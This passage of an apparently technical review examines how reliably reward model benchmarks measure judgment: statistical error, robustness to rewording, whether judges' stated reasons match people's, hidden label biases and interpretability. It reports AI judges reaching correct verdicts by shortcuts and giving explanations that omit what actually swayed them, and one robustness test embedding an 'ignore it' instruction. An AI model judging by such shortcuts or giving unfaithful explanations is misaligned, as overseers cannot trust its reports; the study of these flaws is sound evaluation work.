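| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | ±1.1 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | ±7.6 |
| Average of the six | 1,865 | 84.1 | ±2.1 |

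The average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. About 91% of its variance comes from the three smallest domains, which contain less than a quarter of the items but make up half the weight. Adding 500 Focus items would therefore hardly improve its precision.

These margins apply only to new items, since a scalar model would score 84.1 again on the old ones. NIST, the US government's standards institute, separately estimates accuracy on the existing items, which it calls benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider set of possible items, which it calls generalized accuracy.

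### Whether a two-point lead is real

The next model in Malik and colleagues' table is Contextual AI's LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, with a score of 82.1 and a similar standard error. With only the published scores, a reader would combine the two standard errors as √(1.08² + 1.05²) = 1.5. The Skywork model's lead is then 2 points, with a margin of error of 3. On new items, the Skywork model could plausibly score anywhere from 5 points above LMUnit to 1 point below.

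This calculation doesn't account for both models having judged the same items. On precise instruction following, the Skywork model got about 106 of the 160 items right and LMUnit about 87. Suppose both were right on 80 and both wrong on 47, while the Skywork model alone was right on 26 and LMUnit alone on 7. Only the 33 items that one model got right and the other got wrong bear on which model is better. Miller's paired formula, which uses the difference between the two results on each item, would give a standard error of 3.5 points for the gap, compared with 5.4 for the unpaired formula.

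How much pairing helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between the two models' results:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If the correlation is 0.5 in every domain, the margin of error on the overall lead is about 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead is borderline. If the correlation is 0.7, the margin is about 1.6 points and the same lead is clear. Both correlations are plausible. Land and Bikel left out pairs of models whose results correlated at 0.8 or more, and the highest correlation among the remaining pairs was 0.78.

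Evaluators need item-by-item results to do this, but most published tables give only totals. Land and Bikel mention one archive, Every Eval Ever, that accepts results for individual items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models with a single test of whether any of them differ.

When many models are compared, as in Malik and colleagues' evaluation of more than 100, the top score also tends to be slightly too high by chance. If ten leading models were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would be about 1.7 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because the models are scored on the same items and their errors are therefore correlated.

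Related items add less information than the same number of independent items. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 items, made up of 250 questions in ten languages. For one set of results, Miller found that the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while a formula that treats each question and its translations as a cluster gave 1.62. RM-Bench, which makes nine comparisons per prompt, needs the same correction, as does any benchmark that includes several wordings of each item.

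### Generalizability theory

So far, the choice of items has been the only source of random error considered. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much error comes from each of several sources. Classical test theory instead puts all measurement error into a single term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

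*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that rate learners' writing. A researcher first decides on the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart. In a reward model benchmark, that is the reward models. The researcher then lists the facets, the conditions that could just as acceptably have been different:

- the items;
- the wording of each prompt and response;
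- the response sources, meaning the language models that wrote the responses;
- the judge prompt, meaning the instructions to a generative reward model (a scalar model has none).

Comparisons between reward models are sensitive to interactions, in which a facet such as typos affects some models more than others. If typos lower every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same, but if they lower one model's score by ten points and don't affect another's, the ranking can depend on how many typos the text contains.

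A G-study scores several models under many combinations of conditions and estimates the variance from each source. A D-study uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs. In simplified form, the error variance of a reward model's score relative to the others is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n_{\text{items}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wordings}}}{n_{\text{wordings}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sources}}}{n_{\text{sources}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{n_{\text{prompts}}}$$

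where each *σ*² on the right is the variance of one interaction with the reward model. The table works through an example with invented figures, in squared percentage points. All three designs use four response sources and one judge prompt.

| Source of variance | Invented variance | 400 items, 1 wording | 4,000 items, 1 wording | 400 items, 4 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,600 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
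| Wordings | 16 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Response sources | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Judge prompts | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 25.0 | 21.4 | 13.0 |
| Standard error (points) | | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Using ten times as many items reduces the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.6, because the error from wording doesn't depend on the number of items. Writing the original 400 items in four wordings reduces it from 5.0 to 3.6. An evaluator who considered only the items would report a standard error of 2.0 for the small benchmark and 0.6 for the large one, and so would understate the true error more on the large benchmark.

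*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found errors of this kind in real data. In studies of safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of judge and prompt.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used 350,000 judgments by language models grading other models' answers to measure how far adding items can improve reliability. Its measure was the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences between the graded models, for which 0.8 is a conventional minimum. On MT-Bench, the coefficient with a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items were added. The limit was 0.80 when Anand counted only current judges.

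When the judges chose between two answers instead of rating each from 0 to 5, the limit rose to 0.986. That is encouraging for reward model benchmarks, which mostly count comparisons. But answer order biased the choices. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

Estimates of how much variance comes from wording differ widely. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered benchmark text without changing its meaning. According to *perturber* (2026), wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance in performance, and a single change reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. Messing found that wording explained only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Much of the gap may be because Messing varied the instructions around each question and kept the question itself fixed.

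Running a judge repeatedly with the same instructions won't reveal variance from wording, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out. It may also miss random variation. Anand's first repeat runs looked perfectly consistent because the service returned a stored copy of the earlier answer 99.8% of the time.

### Rewording the original RewardBench

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters items from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should preserve the meaning or at least the ranking of the two responses. Nine changes use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or putting the prompt into a simple cipher. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and speech-recognition errors. The other nine target particular subjects, for example by adding misleading comments to code.

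The team tested ten leading reward models from late 2024, seven scalar and three generative. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, on the relevant items before and after five of the changes.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Correct response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% | 82% |
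| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91% | 75% |
| Final-answer formats swapped in math | 95% | 73% |
| "Bad" after each line of correct code, "good" after each line of wrong code | 93% | 22% |

The math result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In every math item, the correct response puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model can score well by preferring boxes. More items with the same pattern would make the score more precise but no better as a measure of mathematical judgment.

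Swapping the formats had no such effect on InternLM2-20B-Reward, which went from 94% to 95%. The two models were level before the swap and 22 points apart after it, so the effect of wording clearly depended on the reward model. The scalar model with the best original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes, though some of the models had been so close that chance could explain some of the changes in rank.

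Wu and colleagues also tried to train a more stable reward model. For each response *y* in the training data, another language model wrote a paraphrase *ỹ*. The training objective then penalized both errors in predicting the rating *s* and differences between the two scores:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

A larger *α* gives stability more weight, and the team mostly used 10. The next table compares the result with a reward model the team trained in the standard way. Accuracy on changed items is an average over the changes that apply.

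| Category | Standard, original items | Standard, changed items | Stabilized, original items | Stabilized, changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model's accuracy fell by 15 points in chat and 21 in reasoning when the items were changed. The stabilized model had a smaller drop in every category, even though its new training used only paraphrases. That training also lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In safety, the stabilized model was less accurate than the standard model on the changed items too, and its drop was smaller only because it started from a lower score. A benchmark should therefore report accuracy on changed items as well as the size of the drop.

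*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that judge robots' movements. Some were accurate on average but changed their verdicts when the task description was paraphrased, while others were stable but consistently wrong.

Later work suggests that a reward model can become more stable without losing accuracy. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to improve or damage one quality of a response, such as its factuality, and trained the reward model to detect the change. They also paired responses with unrelated questions and labelled those pairs as ties, so that the reward model would learn to ignore polish in an irrelevant answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, and the model also beat the baselines on reWordBench.

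### Testing for a loss of confidence

A change of wording can weaken a reward model's preference without reversing it, which leaves accuracy unchanged. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test for this by comparing the model's confidence on each pair before and after a change. They define confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability that the labelled-better response wins.

Suppose confidence falls by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 on three pairs and rises by 0.01 on a fourth, for an average fall of 0.04. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average fall is at least as large as the observed one. With four pairs there are 16 possible patterns of signs, and two of them give an average fall of 0.04 or more, so the probability is 12.5%, which is too high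 to rule out chance.

The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the differences, here 0.04 / 0.047, or 0.85. Zang and colleagues call a reward model unsuitable for a setting only if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin that the user chooses. They also adjust for running many tests, since some will look significant by chance.

One study applied ten changes to RM-Bench, five to the prompts and five to the responses, and tested 26 reward models, including the Skywork model that scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2. The study classed 21 of the 26 as vulnerable on the chat items. In the results, a positive effect size means a loss of confidence.

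| Change | Effect size | Significant loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks for emphasis | 0.07 | No |
| Prompt: spaces around punctuation | 0.14 | No |
| Prompt: irrelevant username added | 0.19 | Yes |
| Prompt: irrelevant web link added | 0.26 | Yes |
| Prompt: typos | 0.27 | Yes |
| Responses: longer | −0.38 | No |
| Responses: headings and lists | −0.49 | No |
| Responses: synonyms | 0.45 | Yes |
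| Responses: another language | 0.55 | Yes |
| Responses: another language, longer, with headings and lists | 0.17 | Yes |

These figures don't show how many verdicts changed. If confidence fell from about 0.99 to about 0.95 on every pair, the effect size could be huge even though accuracy stayed the same. Such a fall could matter in RLHF but not in best-of-N selection.

A model can also do well in one study and badly in the other. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model had no significant loss under any of Zang and colleagues' ten changes, but in Wu and colleagues' study, paraphrasing cut its accuracy from 83% to 68%. The studies used different items and measures, and paraphrasing changes more of a text than swapping in a few synonyms does. Zang and colleagues also found reward models steadier in math and code than in chat and safety, whereas Wu and colleagues' standard model lost the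 most in reasoning, where some of the changes were deliberately misleading.

Zang and colleagues then trained policies with ten of the reward models, once in ordinary conditions and once with similar changes added to the training. Larger losses of confidence were associated with worse results under the changed conditions (a rank correlation of −0.88). However, they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out medium-risk models tends to make a correlation look stronger.

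### When new wording changes the quality too

A reward model should change its judgment if a rewrite makes a response better or worse. Wu and colleagues accept that exactly equivalent rewrites are hard to produce, so they compare rankings instead of raw scores. Adding the same quotation marks to both responses makes both look slightly odd, but the better one should still rank higher.

That reasoning doesn't cover every change. Deleting a random word could remove a "not" from a correct answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, converting text to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer clearly names two animals. They checked only a small sample of the rewrites by hand. The code comments also differ between the two responses, and a code reviewer might reasonably mark down a program with a misleading comment on every line.

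The objection is stronger against a test of confidence, because confidence should fall when a rewrite blurs a real difference between two responses. The Skywork model's largest losses came from synonyms and translation. Zang and colleagues designed these changes to preserve meaning but write that they "alter the semantic core of the response", so some of those losses may be correct behaviour.

Other results are harder to dismiss. Moving a final answer from a box to a heading doesn't affect whether it is right. Adding a stray username after the question lowered the Skywork model's confidence, even though it doesn't affect which response is better.

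Evaluators can answer much of the objection by deciding in advance which wordings count as equally acceptable, as generalizability theory requires. For a public chatbot, these would include typos and paraphrases but probably not ciphers. People who don't know the original labels could then judge the rewritten pairs, and the benchmark would keep only the pairs where the same response still wins. Neither team tested the Skywork model on reworded RewardBench 2 items, so the 2.1-point margin on its score doesn't account for variation in wording.

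## How a reward model reaches its verdicts

Adding a stray username to a prompt lowers the Skywork model's confidence, so something other than response quality affects its scores. Rewording tests can find such influences one at a time, but they don't show what a reward model normally relies on, which is the subject of response-process evidence. This evidence matters most for the claim that the model's judgment is aligned, because aligned judgment means ranking responses for the right reasons.

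### Right answers for wrong reasons

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and writing 1/4. The answer is correct. The same trick works on 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so a student who doesn't understand fractions could get full marks on a test with just these four questions. The trick fails on 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

A think-aloud study would reveal this. Researchers ask students to say their thoughts aloud as they work, then compare the recordings with the reasoning the test is supposed to require. If students say "I cross out the sixes", the question isn't measuring what its designers intended, no matter how many students get it right.

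Researchers prefer to have people talk through a task as they do it rather than explain their choices afterwards, because people are often poor at explaining their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked to explain their choice, none mentioned position.

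Benchmark scores have the same weakness as the fractions test. Suppose one judge checks facts and is right on 90% of pairs, wherever they come from. Another always picks the better-formatted response, which happens to be correct on this benchmark 90% of the time, so it also scores 90%. If a developer then uses both judges on a policy that formats every response neatly, the first is still right 90% of the time, but the second can only guess.

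### Matching a judge's reasons with people's

Generative reward models write out their reasons, which gives researchers something like a think-aloud record. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaJudge, a procedure for comparing these reasons with those of human annotators.

The test starts with 1,000 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators chose between two responses and explained their choices. GPT-5 split the explanations for each pair into separate points and dropped vague remarks. The test includes only pairs with three to seven points. The judge being tested lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares these reasons with the annotators' points and scores each point from 0, if it is missing or too vague, to 1, if the judge makes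 it in full.

Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

*N* is the number of response pairs, *n*ₖ is the number of human points for pair *k*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the match between human point *i* and the judge's reason *j*. The matching *π* uses each point and each reason at most once, so a broad reason can't earn credit several times. If a judge's only reason is "Response A ignores the instructions", and it matches two of four human points with a score of 0.5 each, the judge gets 0.5/4 = 0.125 for that pair. It would get 0.25 if both matches counted.

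In one item, a user asked for short ads for something called Tips. The ads had to convey that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and they had a limit of 100. The annotators preferred response B. So did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, but for different reasons.

| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names Tips | Missed | Made |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
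| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Made |
| B leaves out playing "in advance" | Missed | Made |
| Share of human points recovered | 0% | 75% |

The reasons o3-mini gave included B's emoji and a heading in B that described the ads as under 100 characters. The heading was accurate, but nothing in the reasons showed that o3-mini had counted the characters. A judge that relies on such a heading would also favour a response that had the heading but broke the limit.

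Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models. Accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but models with similar accuracy could differ widely in their reasons. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash's was well below Gemini 3 Pro's. The best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

The paper calls this problem "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that phrase usually means that a model behaves well during training to protect its own goals. Here it means only that a judge gives right answers for wrong reasons, and nothing in the study suggests that the judge intends to deceive.

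The results are repeatable. Scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced a weaker Qwen model as the matcher (*R*² = 0.983). On 207 creative-writing pairs explained by different annotators, the ranking of the models was similar (rank correlation = 0.85).

A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without a human score on the same task. The published examples combine comments from three annotators, so one careful person working alone would probably miss some points too.

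The human lists are also incomplete. For HelpSteer3, GPT-5 kept only faults, so a judge gets no credit for correctly explaining a response's strengths. In another item, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. GPT-5, as the judge, objected that one response turned to Geoffrey Howe instead of Douglas Hurd, who was one of Thatcher's ministers. An annotator had also noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the procedure discarded the remark as extraneous, so GPT-5's point matched nothing on the list. GPT-5 still scored 100% because its other reasons covered the whole list and extra reasons don't lower the score, even if they are false.

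### How often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer3 to measure how often a judge picks the right response but gives a poor critique, comparing each judge's critique with the human one. Their summary reports poor critiques in 20% to 30% of correct verdicts, but some models did worse. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the RM-R1 family.

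One example compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both factually correct and chose the better-structured one. The human annotator chose the same answer, but because the other contained historical errors.

The same mismatch was very rare when models solved mathematics problems. A wrong method seldom produces the right number, but a judge that guesses between two options is right half the time. Suppose a judge has sound reasons for 60% of its verdicts and guesses on the rest. It is right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. With four options, as in most of RewardBench 2, it would be right on 70% of items, and only one in seven correct verdicts would be a lucky guess. More options don't help if the judge uses a shortcut that reliably picks the labelled answer.

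The measured rates of bad reasoning depend on the comparison method. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the models' critiques, including its own, with those of human annotators. On 49 examples the team had labelled by hand, its judgments matched 39 to 46 of the labels, depending on the similarity measure, but only 36 without a human critique for reference. The true rate may also be lower than measured, because a sound critique can count as flawed if it raises different points from the annotator's.

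### How training changes the reasons

Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning and reward them only for correct verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared this with a reward that multiplies the verdict score by a score for the model's reasons, so a model must do well on both to earn a high reward.

The reasons score is average precision, which gives more credit when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose humans made four points and the judge makes three of them. If the matches are its first, second and fourth reasons, the judge scores (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. If they are its third, fourth and fifth, it scores (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or 0.36.

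Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.37. With verdict-only training, the share of the model's listed reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. These reasons almost disappeared when training rewarded reasons as well. Rewarding reasons alone didn't work, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

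Better reasons also came with more accurate verdicts on other benchmarks. For the larger of two models, adding the reasons reward raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. This supports the idea that a judge with better reasons does better on unfamiliar cases, but doesn't prove it, because the model trained on reasons also received more information about each training pair. The improvement in reasons was mostly limited to the kind of data used in training. On creative writing, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, though verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17.

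Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later reported a similar pattern in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. They trained reward models to list criteria, compare the responses on each one and then give an overall verdict. They added supervision from reference criteria, which guided the choice of what to assess, and from a separate model, the probe, which judged the responses on each criterion without seeing the overall verdict. A reward model that rated its overall winner as better on every criterion would lose reward wherever the probe disagreed.

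The table shows results on HelpSteer3, in percent. All the models were first trained to imitate written evaluations, and all but the one in the top row were then trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training signal | Correct overall verdict | Criteria consistent with people's | Correct verdict on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Verdicts | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
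| Verdicts and reference criteria | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Verdicts and probe | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| Verdicts, reference criteria and probe | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy by about two points but worsened both measures of the evaluation process, a decline that a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed. The reference criteria mainly helped the model choose what to assess, and the probe mainly helped it assess those things correctly. The study isn't fully independent of the earlier one because it used the same dataset and evaluation protocol.

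### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge could make all four points that people made about the Tips ads and still have chosen B because of its emoji, so comparing its reasons with theirs can't rule this out. Researchers can test for it by changing an irrelevant detail, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the change.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of responses. For example, they labelled one response as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when that response was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950. For Claude 3 Haiku judging creative writing, the difference was 71 points. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the dates.

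Some models' explanations did mention the dates. Gemma 3 27B's did so 46% of the time on factual questions, where its verdicts shifted by 37 points. On creative writing, its explanations never mentioned the dates, but its verdicts still shifted by 31 points. A preference for the newer label is sometimes defensible, since an answer written in 1950 might well be out of date, but the explanation should include that preference as a reason when it affects the verdict.

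These were general-purpose models, most of them now old, and the labels were easier to notice than anything in an ordinary benchmark. The results show that a judge's explanation can leave out an influence on its verdict, but not that explanations are usually false.

Explanations can also change when the verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older method that extracts sentences. They hid the source labels, showed them correctly or swapped them. When swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, they measured whether the explanation moved towards the false label. They report that labels and meaningless badges both had substantial effects of this kind.

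The proposed remedy makes the judge write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, before it scores or ranks anything. It can't edit the notes afterwards and must base its scores and ranking on them. Judges were much less sensitive to irrelevant labels under this procedure, which makes it harder to choose a winner first and then write notes to justify the choice. A preference could still affect which passages the judge cites.

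### Scoring every one-word answer

A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so researchers have to infer what it responds to from its scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. A token is a word, part of a word or other short piece of text that a language model processes as a unit. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

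Christian, Kirk and colleagues tested ten leading models from RewardBench, including three earlier Skywork models. One developer had built two of the reward models, one on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma version gave some of its highest scores to forms of "love", while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest. Both models ranked words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom, among slurs and violent words in one and fragments of computer code in the other. The researchers suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses used for training.

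Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For this prompt, the effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. A word's frequency doesn't make it a better answer, so the effect may be left over from the base model's training to predict text.

The method finds preferences that a benchmark would miss because nobody thought to write an item about them. In this study, sharing a base model explained little of the overall similarity between the models' rankings after adjustment for RewardBench rank. The regression coefficient was 0.05 for base model and 0.69 for rank.

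### Values inherited from the base model

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), focused on particular values and found a clearer difference between base models. The team used word lists that psychologists had compiled for agency, which covers individual achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships (such as "love" and "family"). They gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts, half asking about the greatest thing ever or something similar and half about the worst.

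On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, so the Gemma-based models weren't giving high scores to words like "love" regardless of the prompt.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium. If the values in both groups followed bell curves, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both groups averaged more communion words than agency words in their top 10 answers. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

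The base models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words, before any training on instructions or preferences. To see whether preference data would remove it, the researchers trained reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

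That figure may not apply to other base models or training methods. The gap between Qwen-based reward models and the other two groups remained after training on 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's language abilities, which may have preserved the base model's values too.

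Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B also has a Llama base, but its developers trained it on 26 million pairs, about 245 times as many as in the largest of these experiments. The additional training data may have removed the bias. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 version on the same pairs, so running the search on both models would test this directly.

A reward model's preference for "love" or "freedom" is a problem because it doesn't come from the people whose judgments the model is supposed to represent, even though neither answer is wrong and the preference itself could be harmless. Most RewardBench 2 domains can't detect it because they compare better answers with worse ones. The Ties domain comes closest to detecting it, since it penalizes a strong preference among equally correct answers.

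One-word answers to grand questions are also far from normal use. Reward models mostly learn from full responses, so a lone word may get an odd score just because it is unusual. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found similar patterns in longer answers, but those came from an automated search for high-scoring strings of tokens, not from ordinary writing. A more realistic test would compare full answers of equal quality, such as career advice that stresses independence and career advice that stresses family.

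### Looking inside the model

An open scalar model also allows researchers to study the calculation that produces a score. The final step is simple. The model multiplies a long list of internal numbers, *h*, by a fixed list of weights, *w*, and adds a constant:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Each layer of the network adds to *h*, so the reward is the sum of the layers' contributions. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that calculates these contributions and shows where in the network a preference forms. In an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers.

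However, a component can contribute a lot to the score and still matter little to the verdict. Nadaf tested this by replacing a component's activity on one response with its activity on the other and measuring the change in reward. On one helpfulness pair, the last layer's main processing block contributed the most to the score, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of the corresponding block in the first layer changed the reward by 30 points. Across three pairs, one for each category tested, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26. Three pairs are too few for a general estimate, but they show that a chart of contributions doesn't explain a verdict.

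The software can also look for internal directions that correspond to concepts such as agreement, then push the model along them. Pushing the earlier Skywork model along the agreement, confidence or hedging direction raised its reward. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so these directions probably capture something besides the concepts they are named after. The agreement result is therefore weak evidence that the model rewards flattery.

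Another approach is to build a reward model that is easier to inspect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their reward is a weighted sum of these features:

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where *zᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* is active and *wᵢ* is its weight. GPT-4o described each feature from examples of text that activated it. One feature for harmful advice had a negative weight, for instance. When the researchers changed the weight of a single safety feature, scores rose for the correct responses to RewardBench 2's safety prompts and barely moved for other responses. This is stronger evidence than a written explanation, because they changed part of the calculation and saw the expected effect.

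Their best model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of the earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, so the easier-to-inspect design doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. But the feature descriptions can be misleading. A feature that GPT-4o linked to ethical considerations was also active on the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A reward model could therefore score a response higher for ethics just because it ends politely. The method also explains only reward models built this way, so a developer who wanted to inspect the current Skywork model's judgments like this would have to train a new model and benchmark it again.

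## Whether the score predicts results in use

Many developers would accept a reward model whose internal workings they can't inspect if it reliably picked good responses and trained good policies. Kane's extrapolation inference is the step from a high benchmark score to the expectation that the model will do both. Researchers test this inference by using reward models to pick responses or train policies, then measuring the quality of the resulting responses.

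Best-of-N and RLHF need separate evidence. Only RLHF depends on the size of the scores and changes the policy during training, so a benchmark could predict results well for one method and badly for the other.

### A stand-in for human judgment

Measuring true quality usually takes human judges, which is expensive. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided this by using a reward model in place of the judges. They trained ten reward models from the same base model on the same prompts, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then chose one as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as true quality, and treated the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. They repeated this with each model as the golden one, which gave 90 pairs of a golden model and a proxy.

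For each pair, the team optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the proxy, by best-of-N or by PPO, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

*J* is the average golden score, *π*₀ is the starting policy, *π* is the policy optimized against the proxy, and *π*\* is the policy optimized against the golden model itself. If their averages are 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0, the proxy delivered 60% of the possible gain. (The paper calls this measure "policy regret", although higher values are better.)

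Accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated with the share of gain at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The correlations may also be weaker outside this set-up, in which the reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong. In a further best-of-N test, Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation among reward models trained on different portions of the data.

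They also looked at which test items predict results best. Having the policy itself write the test responses didn't consistently help, though one would expect it to. The rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-N, the most predictive items compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, they compared very good responses with middling ones, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards high-quality responses, which the reward model then has to tell apart.

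Matching the subject of the benchmark items to that of the prompts improved prediction only for best-of-N. Accuracy on math items had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on math prompts, while no other category exceeded 0.34. After PPO, the correlation with results on math prompts was only 0.15 for math items, compared with 0.31 for safety items. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because they all change the same policy.

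### If errors were random noise

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict in the simplest case. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

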